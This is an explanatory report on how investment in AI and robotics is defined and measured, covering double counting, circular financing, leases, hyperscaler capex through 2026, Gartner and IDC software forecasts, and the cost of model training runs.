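# Investment in AI and in robotics: how much is spent, how uncertain the figures are, and what they say about future capability

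## What is counted as investment in AI and in robotics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with thinking, such as writing, programming or recognising objects in a picture. Robotics is the engineering of machines that move and handle things under automatic control. Investors, companies and governments put money into both, but currently far more into AI. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent more than $400 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The best-known annual figure for robotics is the number of new industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, put at 542,000 worldwide in 2024.

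Dollar figures can't be compared directly with counts of machines, and often can't be compared with each other. People use the word "investment" for at least five quantities, and one payment can be counted in several of them.

### Five quantities with one name

Money raised is what investors give a company, usually in exchange for shares. For a private company, this is usually called venture funding. *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, in 2023 and 2024, and another $5 billion in 2026. In robotics, start-ups from Shanghai to Silicon Valley are raising hundreds of millions of dollars to build the "brains" of robots (VerWey, *Physical AI*, 2026). Money raised is different from a company's valuation. If an investor pays a company $10 million for a 1% stake, the implied valuation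 is $1 billion, but the company has raised only $10 million.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. In AI, most of it goes into data centres, and the largest spenders are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use, costs roughly $8.2 billion. About $5.6 billion of that is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure.

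A carmaker that buys a welding arm is also making a capital expenditure, though a much smaller one. VerWey puts the price of an industrial robot between $20,000 and $150,000. The usual statistic for such purchases is installation value, the total price of the industrial robots installed in a year. It usually leaves out the cost of fitting them into a production line, so the factory spends more than the installation value. It may also leave out the gripper, because the definition in IEEE's *Industrial robots* covers the arm, its drives and sensors, and its controller, but excludes the tool at the end of the arm and the fixtures that hold the workpiece.

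Research and development (R&D) spending covers researchers' wages and, at an AI laboratory, the computing they use to train and test models. In *Where are companies across the AI value chain really investing?* (2026), the financial data company MSCI calculated that companies across the "AI value chain" account for about 42% of the world's R&D spending. MSCI's value chain runs from companies that adopt AI to those that supply hardware and energy, and the 42% includes all their research, whether or not it concerns AI. In robotics, R&D includes engineering work at the carmakers Tesla and XPeng, which are both developing humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human body plan). Adding up the budgets of robotics companies would leave this work out.

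Suppliers' revenue is the money sellers receive from their customers. The standard example in AI is Nvidia's revenue from chips. In robotics, examples include what a manufacturer such as FANUC earns from robot arms, or what a smaller firm earns from the motors and gearboxes inside them.

End-user spending is what the final buyers of a product or service pay for it in a year. AI laboratories charge software developers by the amount of text a model processes, and sell subscriptions to companies and consumers (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). When a hospital buys a surgical robot, it is also an end user, and its purchase counts as the hospital's capex, the manufacturer's revenue and end-user spending, so the same robot may appear in three different totals. When a cloud company buys a chip for a data centre, the end users are the customers of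 the cloud company's customers.

### One dollar, counted four times

Carpinelli and colleagues divide the AI industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centres and rent out computing, and laboratories that train models. Several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, buy much of their computing from cloud providers. Suppose investors give such a laboratory $100, and it spends all of it developing a model. All the figures below are invented.

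| What happens | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---:|---|
| Investors buy shares in the laboratory | $100 | Money raised |
| The laboratory pays $20 in wages and $80 for rented computing | $100 | R&D |
| The cloud company receives the rent | $80 | Suppliers' revenue |
| The cloud company buys chips | $60 | Capex |
| The chip maker receives the payment | $60 | Suppliers' revenue |

Every line is correct, and the lines add up to $400, but only $100 entered the chain. Of that, $20 paid for research staff, $60 paid for chips, and $20 stayed with the cloud company to cover electricity, its own staff and profit. If the laboratory's customers then pay $30 in subscriptions, that is new money, but it too is counted more than once when the laboratory spends it on computing.

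National statisticians avoid this double counting by separating final purchases from intermediate inputs, which are things one business buys in order to produce something else. They count only the final purchases, because the price of a final product already includes the cost of its inputs. Published investment totals seldom include this correction, so anyone who adds together venture funding, capex and chip revenue has to make it themselves.

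The overlap is harder to spot because a cloud company normally buys the chips first and collects rent for them over several years. The same dollar may appear as capex in one year and as cloud revenue over the next three or four.

### When the supplier pays the customer

The investor is sometimes also the chip maker, although the table shows them as separate companies. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, describes circular financing as a deal in which a chip maker or hyperscaler takes a stake in an AI laboratory or a smaller cloud company, or lends it money, and the recipient commits to buying chips or computing from its backer. Nvidia has backed the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale in this way.

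If $30 of the invented $100 comes from the chip maker, the chip maker still reports $60 of revenue, but it is only $30 better off in cash, before the cost of making the chips. In return for its $30 it owns shares, which may turn out to be worth a great deal or nothing. The chips are real and installed, so capex remains a fair record of what companies built, but the chip maker's revenue becomes a weaker sign of what outside customers want.

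Anthropic is in a similar position. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in the company and sell it computing power. Baker argues that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays them comes from the two companies, either directly or indirectly, because their backing persuaded others to invest. The indirect effect is plausible but hard to quantify. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that an ordinary venture investor presses a young company to limit its infrastructure spending, whereas an investor who sells the infrastructure gains when that spending rises.

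Suppliers can also help customers finance purchases without providing cash. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how Broadcom and Google back Anthropic's future payments for hardware, which makes banks and funds willing to lend the money up front. The loans bring in new money from outside, but the sellers still carry part of the risk.

Circular financing matters for investment statistics because it makes the underlying demand hard to gauge, as Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The practice isn't improper in itself. Baker sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer, and Fortune (2025) noted that suppliers finance their buyers in many industries. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told the German broadcaster DW that he saw no systemic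 risk to the industry because the largest companies' finances are so strong. That addresses whether the suppliers could absorb losses, but demand would still be hard to measure.

### Buying, leasing and promising

A company that needs a $10 billion data centre (again an invented price) can buy it, which adds $10 billion to its capex. It can also take a finance lease, a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase. Some published capex totals include finance leases and others leave them out. Or it can take an operating lease, an ordinary rental, at perhaps $1 billion a year. The rent then counts as a running cost and capex does not change, although the building and the chips inside it are the same.

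Hyperscalers have been moving towards renting buildings. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, describes the typical arrangement. The hyperscaler holds a minority stake in a project, commits to long leases and may guarantee some of the project's obligations, while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. Counting only hyperscalers' capex misses these buildings. Adding the capex of the developers who own them fills the gap, but it counts a building twice if the tenant took a finance lease and included that lease in its own capex total.

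The gap between money announced and money spent is wider. In September 2025 Fortune described Nvidia as investing $100 billion in OpenAI. The agreement was a letter of intent for up to that amount, and by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Anyone who had counted the $100 billion as 2025 investment would have had to remove it. In July 2026 Axios reported, in *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, that Nvidia was exploring a way to guarantee the financing of a data centre for OpenAI. The News International put the guarantee at $250 billion. Even if Nvidia signed a guarantee of that size, it would pay only if another party failed to, so it might never spend anything.

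*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) ranks figures for AI deals by how legally binding the commitments behind them are. Signed or filed contracts are the strongest, followed by announced agreements and letters of intent, and then by totals compiled by analysts and journalists. The widely repeated totals of $800 billion or more for all the circular deals belong in the weakest group because they combine commitments of every strength.

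Even firm obligations are not yet spending. The US Federal Reserve found that seven large technology companies together have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt, as Lichtenberg reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Over $1 trillion of this is leases that the companies have signed but that have not begun. The other $2 trillion or more is take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual value guarantees, which compensate an owner if equipment loses more value than expected. The Fed did not discount the amounts, so a dollar due many years from now counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. The $3 trillion is best read as a ceiling on payments over many years, and should not be compared with one year's capex.

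### Flows, stocks and prices

Capex for 2025 is a flow, an amount per year, while the value of all the data centres standing at the end of 2025 is a stock, an amount at one moment. Lichtenberg's article gives both kinds of figure for debt. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, and the public debt outstanding came to more than $1.1 trillion. Adding the two would double-count much of the new debt, which is already part of the outstanding total.

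Robot counts can also refer to either one year's additions or the total in use. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, while Amazon's one million robots, a number VerWey quotes from the company, are all the machines it has in operation. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly. Stocks also shrink as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, so ten years of spending add up to more than the value of the equipment still in use.

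Investment figures also differ in whether they adjust for inflation. A nominal figure uses the prices of the time, and a real figure removes inflation. Carpinelli and colleagues use both. They report that US private fixed investment grew 7.1% in real terms in the first quarter of 2025, but they use nominal figures when they say that technology investment had not expanded so fast since the 1980s. Either measure is legitimate, as long as a series uses only one.

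Investment figures need a separate adjustment for quality, which for computing can outweigh the adjustment for inflation. If a buyer replaces a $100 chip after two years with another $100 chip that does three times the work, nominal investment is unchanged but the buyer has three times as much computing. If a shortage then doubles the price of the second chip, spending doubles but the amount of computing stays the same. Similarly, when robot arms become cheaper and their sensors improve, the value of installations can fall in a year when factories gain capacity. The quality-adjusted quantity is more useful than nominal spending for judging what the machines might be able to do, but it is much harder to find.

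### Where AI stops and robotics starts

Factory robots have a settled definition. IFR follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". The robot may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and it must be used for automation in an industrial setting. The manipulator is usually an arm, and the axes are the independent directions in which it can move. The terms "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" exclude automatic machines that can perform only one operation.

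Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial automation. The classification depends on use, so the same arm is an industrial robot when it assembles parts and a service robot when it serves food. IFR reports service robots separately, with more than 199,000 sold for professional use in 2024.

AI has no comparable boundary. National statistics include it in broader categories, such as software and computer equipment, and Carpinelli and colleagues point out that hyperscalers do not formally divide their cloud revenue between AI and conventional services such as web hosting. AI and robotics also overlap, and investors now call the overlap "physical AI". VerWey uses this term for systems that perceive and act on the physical world, and "embodied AI" more narrowly for systems with a body of their own. Companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

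Whether self-driving cars count as robotics depends on the definition. Nvidia's description of physical AI includes them, but IFR's definition of a robot does not, so a $1 billion fund for driverless taxis would add to a physical AI total but not to IFR's robot statistics. IFR also excludes drones, including military ones, however autonomous they are. A draft of the ISO vocabulary classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot because it lacks some of a robot's characteristics.

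IFR does not count software, so it excludes robot foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots. The companies that build them raise money as robotics start-ups, AI start-ups, or both. Spending on the data centres that train robots is even harder to classify. Developers train robots in simulation on the same general kind of hardware that trains chatbots, and the cost is recorded as part of a cloud company's capex. Hyperscalers do not even separate AI from web hosting in their revenue, so an outsider has little chance of isolating the share that serves robots.

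A sensible rule is to classify investment by what the money buys. Chips and data centres count as AI even when they are used to train robots, robot arms and humanoid bodies count as robotics, and cars and drones are counted separately. This rule somewhat understates spending on robotics, because part of the cost of a capable robot is now computing. It also doesn't clearly place developers of robot foundation models, which can reasonably be counted under either AI or robotics, as long as they aren't counted under both.

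## How much is being spent on AI chips and data centres?

Most spending on AI hardware is capital expenditure (capex) by a few hyperscalers, which publish their capex every quarter. A chart from the American asset manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, puts their combined capex at $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change on the year before |
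|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |

Hyperscalers' spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. They were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the AI boom affected their accounts, so the later totals are not all AI spending.

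The chart doesn't name its companies, but $416 billion is consistent with Van Nieuwerburgh's total of more than $400 billion for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, Bloomberg calculated $359 billion for the same companies without Oracle, up from $31 billion about a decade earlier. Oracle's absence explains part of the gap, and the treatment of leases probably explains some of the rest. Vanguard lists $777 billion for 2026 alongside the actual figures, but this must be a forecast because the year isn't over.

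### The third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' results. That is nearly as much as Vanguard gives for all hyperscalers in the whole of 2024.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|
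| Amazon (with finance leases) | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% |

Without finance leases, Amazon's amount for the third quarter of 2026 is smaller, at $75.9 billion. This can be calculated from its cash flows, because free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. For the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of operating cash flow and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion, so its capex, after deducting asset sales and incentives, was $210.7 billion. The same method gives $169.0 billion for the twelve months to June. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the difference of $41.7 billion is how much more Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon spent $34.2 billion in that earlier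 quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, and adding the two gives $75.9 billion.

*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on Amazon's earnings call, gives the same $75.9 billion. Using that figure lowers the four companies' total to about $207 billion. For calendar 2025, the same method applied to Amazon's annual results gives capex of $128.3 billion, which agrees with the $128 billion reported by D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

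The other three amounts are more straightforward. Alphabet's managers gave its figure on the company's earnings call, and it was a record, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Meta's figure comes from its financial report and includes the principal it repaid on finance leases, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

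*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. The shortfall seems to reflect limited supply more than reluctance to spend. Fitzgerald writes that Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while revenue from its cloud business, Azure, grew 48%.

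In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent more than $515 billion, already well above Vanguard's total for 2025. Their guidance for the full year totals $720 billion to $740 billion.

### What the money buys

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to the earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a single 200-megawatt campus is similar, with computing equipment accounting for 68% of the cost.

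Three months earlier, in July, Alphabet planned to put around 60% of its 2026 capex into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Comparing this split with the October one can't show whether the company shifted towards servers, because networking equipment is grouped with data centres in July and with servers in October.

Data centre buildings also last much longer than servers. In its accounts, Alphabet generally spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over a useful life of six years, and the cost of data centres over seven to 40 years. If the 65/35 split applied to all of its $51.4 billion, the servers and networking equipment cost about $33.4 billion, which adds $5.6 billion a year to its expenses for six years. The data centres cost about $18 billion, which adds between $0.5 billion a year if everything in them lasts 40 years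 and $2.6 billion a year if everything lasts seven.

Some capex only replaces old equipment. A company with $60 billion of servers and a six-year replacement cycle has to spend about $10 billion a year to keep its fleet the same size. So far replacement is probably a small part of the total, because the servers reaching the end of their six years in 2026 were bought in 2020, when the hyperscalers' entire capex was $97 billion. The much larger purchases of 2025 will need replacing around 2031.

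Useful lives are estimates, and companies revise them. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the useful lives it assigns to its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). A longer life lowers the expense a company records each year, but doesn't change what it paid.

About three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the computing for AI. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, gave this breakdown on the company's earnings call, according to the Chinese business report *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). The company also added 24 data centres during the quarter.

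Short-lived assets had accounted for only half of Microsoft's capex a year earlier, and for about 66% in the three quarters in between, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The news service takes the change as a sign that Microsoft is prioritising equipment that quickly produces revenue. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Memory and storage became more expensive, which raises the cost of a server. Finance leases also made up a smaller part of Microsoft's capex. If those leases are mostly for buildings, the share of short-lived assets would have risen even if Microsoft had bought the same number of servers.

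Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reports. At that pace it would install roughly 570,000 in a quarter. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had capex of $51.1 billion in the third quarter, or about $90,000 for each of those chips. This is much more than a chip's price because the $51.1 billion also paid for buildings, cooling, networks and ordinary servers.

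### Beyond the four largest companies

The market-research firm TrendForce follows nine companies: the four above, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts that their combined capex will rise 106% in 2026 to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That growth rate implies that the nine spent about $465 billion in 2025, $106 billion more than Bloomberg's total for the first four. If TrendForce and Bloomberg define capex the same way, the difference is what Oracle and the four Chinese companies spent together, which is less than Amazon spent alone.

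Dell'Oro, another market-research firm, covers a wider range of companies: the ten largest cloud companies, smaller cloud companies, telecoms operators and other businesses that run their own data centres. In June 2026 it raised its forecast of worldwide data-centre capex for the year to more than $1 trillion, according to *Dell’Oro*, a post on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. The total includes specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and "sovereign" cloud providers, which supply computing that a government wants under national control. Dell'Oro's research director, Baron Fung, says that these providers and some large businesses are buying more AI infrastructure, although uncertain returns and a lack of suitable facilities are limiting how much they buy.

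Dell'Oro forecasts $1 trillion of spending worldwide, about $43 billion more than the $957 billion TrendForce forecasts for nine companies. Everyone else will spend more than that $43 billion, because TrendForce counts all of its nine companies' capex, including Amazon's spending on robots and satellites, while Dell'Oro counts only data centres. Dell'Oro also published its forecast before Amazon and Alphabet raised their guidance in July. The two forecasts aren't enough to work out how much more everyone else will spend.

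Some data centres meant for the four largest companies are also missing from their capex. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's partners are responsible for the other 80%, about $33 billion. Fitzgerald is unsure how Meta will account for its own 20%, so that share may not appear in its capex either.

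### How much of the capex is for AI?

Hyperscalers don't report their AI capex separately. Alphabet said that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, and Amazon attributes the increase in its purchases of property and equipment primarily to AI, but neither company gives a percentage.

The commonly cited estimate of AI's share of spending is 75%. It appears in an IEEE ComSoc post, below a table generated by the AI search engine Perplexity, with no method given. In November 2025 the research firm CreditSights forecast that five companies would spend $602 billion in 2026, and the post takes 75% of that to get about $450 billion for AI. Four of those companies now expect to spend at least $720 billion in total, so the $450 billion is out of date, though the 75% share could still be about right.

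A cruder estimate compares 2025 with the years before the boom. In 2022 and 2023 the hyperscalers' capex averaged about $156 billion a year. If their other spending had stayed at that level, the remaining $260 billion of their 2025 capex, or 63%, would be for AI. But their other businesses were growing too. If other spending had instead risen 20% a year from its 2023 level, it would have reached $222 billion in 2025, and the AI share would be 47%. Some of the spending before 2023 was also for AI, which raises the estimate.

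Suppliers' sales provide a narrower measure. According to the Perplexity summary, GPUs and the AI chips that hyperscalers design for themselves account for about a third of all data-centre capex. A third of Dell'Oro's $1 trillion would be more than $330 billion in 2026, and chip makers' data-centre revenue should be roughly that much if both figures are right. The two won't match exactly, because a chip maker records a sale when it ships the chip, which may be months before a server containing it reaches a data centre. Adding server makers' revenue would count the same chips twice. Nvidia's revenue alone would be too low, because Alphabet and Amazon also use chips of their own design. Sales by Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, which led the branded server market in early 2026, are also an incomplete guide, because manufacturers of unbranded servers took most of the revenue.

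A third is a minimum for the AI share, because AI chips also need memory, networking, power and a building. How much to add depends on what counts as AI, since some servers without AI chips may exist only because of AI. Fung says that hyperscalers are also buying general-purpose equipment, partly to run AI agents and to store the data that AI systems use. Jassy told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more ordinary computing and storage.

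Amazon's capex figure needs a separate correction, because much of the spending isn't for data centres. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as more than 73%, which doesn't match those two amounts.) Some of the rest went on warehouse robots, which count as robotics spending.

A reasonable range for the AI share is between half and three-quarters. Applied to Vanguard's total, that is about $210 billion to $310 billion in 2025. The companies don't publish the data needed for a more precise figure.

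### AI hardware in the American economy

American businesses were investing at a rate of $4.3 trillion a year in early 2026, according to Axios. This official measure covers all the offices, factories, machines and software they buy. The four largest hyperscalers' capex of $359 billion in 2025 equals about 8% of that total, and the capex they have forecast for 2026 equals about 17%. Walmart, by far the largest American retailer, accounts for about 2% of consumer spending by comparison, according to Axios. The $359 billion equals a little over 1% of total US output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year.

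These percentages overstate AI's share of the American economy, because the four companies build data centres in many countries and not all of their capex is for AI. The percentages are an upper limit on what these companies contribute, but they leave out every other company that is building data centres.

Official construction statistics give a much smaller figure. The US Census Bureau counted $41 billion of data-centre construction in 2025, 32% more than in 2024 (Richter, *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings*). That is about 1% of business investment. The Bureau includes cooling systems and built-in electrical equipment but leaves out servers and racks, which are most of the cost. Data-centre construction was 4.4 times its 2020 level, or about three times after adjusting for the 41% rise in non-residential construction prices over roughly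 the same period.

$41 billion seems low even for buildings alone. If the four largest companies had each spent 35% of their 2025 capex on data centres, the share Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026, the total would be about $125 billion. Data centres abroad must account for part of the difference. Land and Amazon's warehouses may also contribute, since they count towards capex but not towards data-centre construction.

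The Census figures also show that spending on building factories for computers, electronics and electrical equipment, including chip plants, rose from $9 billion in 2020 to $104 billion in 2025. Some of those factories will supply data centres, but adding their cost to hyperscaler capex would count it twice, because chip prices include it.

Capex also overstates the effect on gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what a country produces within its borders. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, and subtracting imports. Suppose a company spends $100 on an American data centre, including $50 on servers made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $50, so GDP rises by $50. The subtraction removes the $50 of servers already counted in investment, so the imports themselves don't reduce American output.

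The effect on economic growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. A company that spends $100 billion every year adds to GDP each year, but adds to GDP growth only in the first. Hyperscaler capex rose by $175 billion in 2025, or about 0.6% of US output. If, purely for illustration, half of that increase had gone on imports or projects abroad, the direct contribution to growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points.

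The net effect could be smaller still, because AI projects compete with other projects for money and materials. Axios points out that heavy borrowing by technology companies can raise interest costs for everyone else, and that land used for a data centre might otherwise have held a warehouse.

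## How much is being spent on AI software and on building models?

Spending on AI software is harder to measure than spending on hardware. Companies record the servers they buy as capital spending, but developing a model mostly involves paying for wages and rented computing, which American accounting rules generally treat as running costs. Many AI laboratories are also private and don't publish full accounts.

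Sales of finished software are also hard to interpret. Many customers get AI as a feature of a product they already pay for, such as an email program or an accounting system, and the whole package has one price. The market-research firms that publish totals don't all use the same rule for deciding how much of that price to count as AI spending.

### Gartner's and IDC's categories

In November 2026 the market-research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 47.5% in 2027, to about $4 trillion. *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, gives the full breakdown. Both columns of dollar amounts are forecasts.

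| Category | 2026 | 2027 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion | 57% |
| AI services | $576 billion | $746 billion | 21% |
| AI software | $458 billion | $649 billion | 17% |
| AI cybersecurity | $51 billion | $86 billion | 2% |
| AI agents and assistants | $30 billion | $67 billion | 1% |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion | 1% |
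| Platforms for building AI | $36 billion | $47 billion | 1% |
| AI data | $3 billion | $6 billion | under 1% |
| Total | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion | |

Gartner's infrastructure category covers much more than data centres, including AI chips, personal computers and phones. Servers built for AI account for $528 billion of the 2026 amount, or about a third. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), an industry analyst's commentary on the July edition, points out that Gartner counts both a chip and the server that contains it. *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), from Gartner's rival IDC, forecasts $497 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026, which is less than a third of Gartner's infrastructure total but close to the part Gartner attributes to servers.

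AI services include the work of consultants who plan AI projects, prepare data and connect new systems to old ones. They also include "indirect" services, which customers get through software and cloud purchases. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects indirect services to overtake consulting-led work in 2028, so the line between services and software is likely to become less clear.

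The narrowest measure of spending on AI software is what customers pay for models and for platforms for building their own AI systems. Gartner put this at $39 billion in 2025 and forecast $64 billion for 2026, according to ANI's *AI Market to Grow 63% to $64 Billion by 2026* (2026). The much larger "AI software" category, $458 billion in 2026, is mostly spending on AI built into other products.

IDC divides AI spending into infrastructure, platforms and tools, AI-enabled applications, and services. *The AI Supercycle* (Whalen, 2026), a presentation by IDC's chief research officer, forecasts that enterprises will spend $400 billion on AI platforms and services in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2029.

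*European AI spending is on track to reach nearly $470 billion* (Zorz, 2026) reports IDC's newest regional breakdown, in which software accounts for 54.9% of European AI spending in 2026. In Gartner's worldwide table, software's share is only 17%, or 22% with all the smaller categories added. The two firms' definitions explain part of this difference, since Gartner's infrastructure line includes phones and counts chips twice. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the companies building the most data centres are American.

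### How much of it is existing software with a new label?

The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending*, a trade-press article from January 2026, reports that Gartner moves a database or business application into the AI category when its vendor adds AI functions, even minor ones. This increases the AI software total, and totals for cloud computing once grew in the same way. Gartner said in January 2026 that businesses would most often get AI from their existing software supplier that year.

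Gartner's July forecast for 2030 supports this description. Its whole AI software line of $1.21 trillion consists of $1 trillion for AI agents embedded in business software and $206 billion for embedded chatbots and assistants. The estimate for embedded chatbots in 2025 was just under $206 billion, about 13 times the $15.5 billion that customers paid for generative models that year. Businesses are unlikely to have paid that much extra for chatbots. More likely, Gartner counted much of the price of the programs that contained them as AI spending.

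In its May edition, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI software at $283 billion in 2025 and forecast $453 billion for 2026. The 2024 figure, $141 billion, comes from an older edition, in which Gartner (2025) still separated applications from infrastructure software. For a rough comparison, in July 2026 Gartner put spending on all software at $1,271 billion in 2025, up 13.9%, and forecast $1,468 billion for 2026.

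| Year | All software | AI software | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | $1,116 billion | $141 billion | $975 billion |
| 2025 | $1,271 billion | $283 billion | $988 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1,468 billion | $453 billion | $1,015 billion |

Spending on AI software grows by about $313 billion in two years, while spending on all other software grows by $40 billion, or 4%. Customers may have stopped increasing their spending on ordinary software, or Gartner may have reclassified ordinary software as AI software when vendors added AI features. Both have probably happened, but Gartner's published tables don't show how much each contributed.

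How much of AI software's growth is new spending depends on how fast the software market would have grown without AI. At 10% a year from 2024, the market would reach $1,350 billion in 2026, so AI would have added $118 billion of new spending. The other $195 billion of AI software's growth, or 62%, would be relabelled products or money that customers moved from other software. That share falls to 24% if the market would have grown only 5% a year, and rises to 94% at 2025's actual rate of 13.9%. Since 10% is not unusual for software, more than half is a reasonable guess, but a very uncertain one.

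IDC's rule appears stricter. *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) counts an application only if AI is "central and critical" to what it does. That would include a fraud detector built on machine learning but exclude a spreadsheet with an optional assistant. Vendors can still redesign an old product around AI, which would move its existing sales into the total.

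### What laboratories spend on building models

Gartner's $28 billion for generative models is what customers pay to use them. The cost of developing them is separate, and the best evidence on it comes from Epoch AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined how much of the research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller laboratories in China, MiniMax and Z.ai, went on final training runs. These runs produce the models that a company releases.

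MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. To estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs, they started from the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

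Denain and Wu assumed that the chips were Nvidia H800s, which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% of that peak takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Neither the share of peak nor the price is known exactly, so for the main stage of training they assumed that chips achieve roughly 15% to 35% of their peak and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a central estimate and a range for each company.

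They also matched spending in each period to models released about three months later, to allow for the delay between spending and release.

| Laboratory | Period of spending | Research computing | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
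| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The money that AI companies didn't spend on final training runs went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models they never released. Published estimates of what it cost to "train" a model usually cover only the final run, so the full cost of developing it can be several times higher. In 2024, OpenAI's total development cost was about ten times the cost of its final runs.

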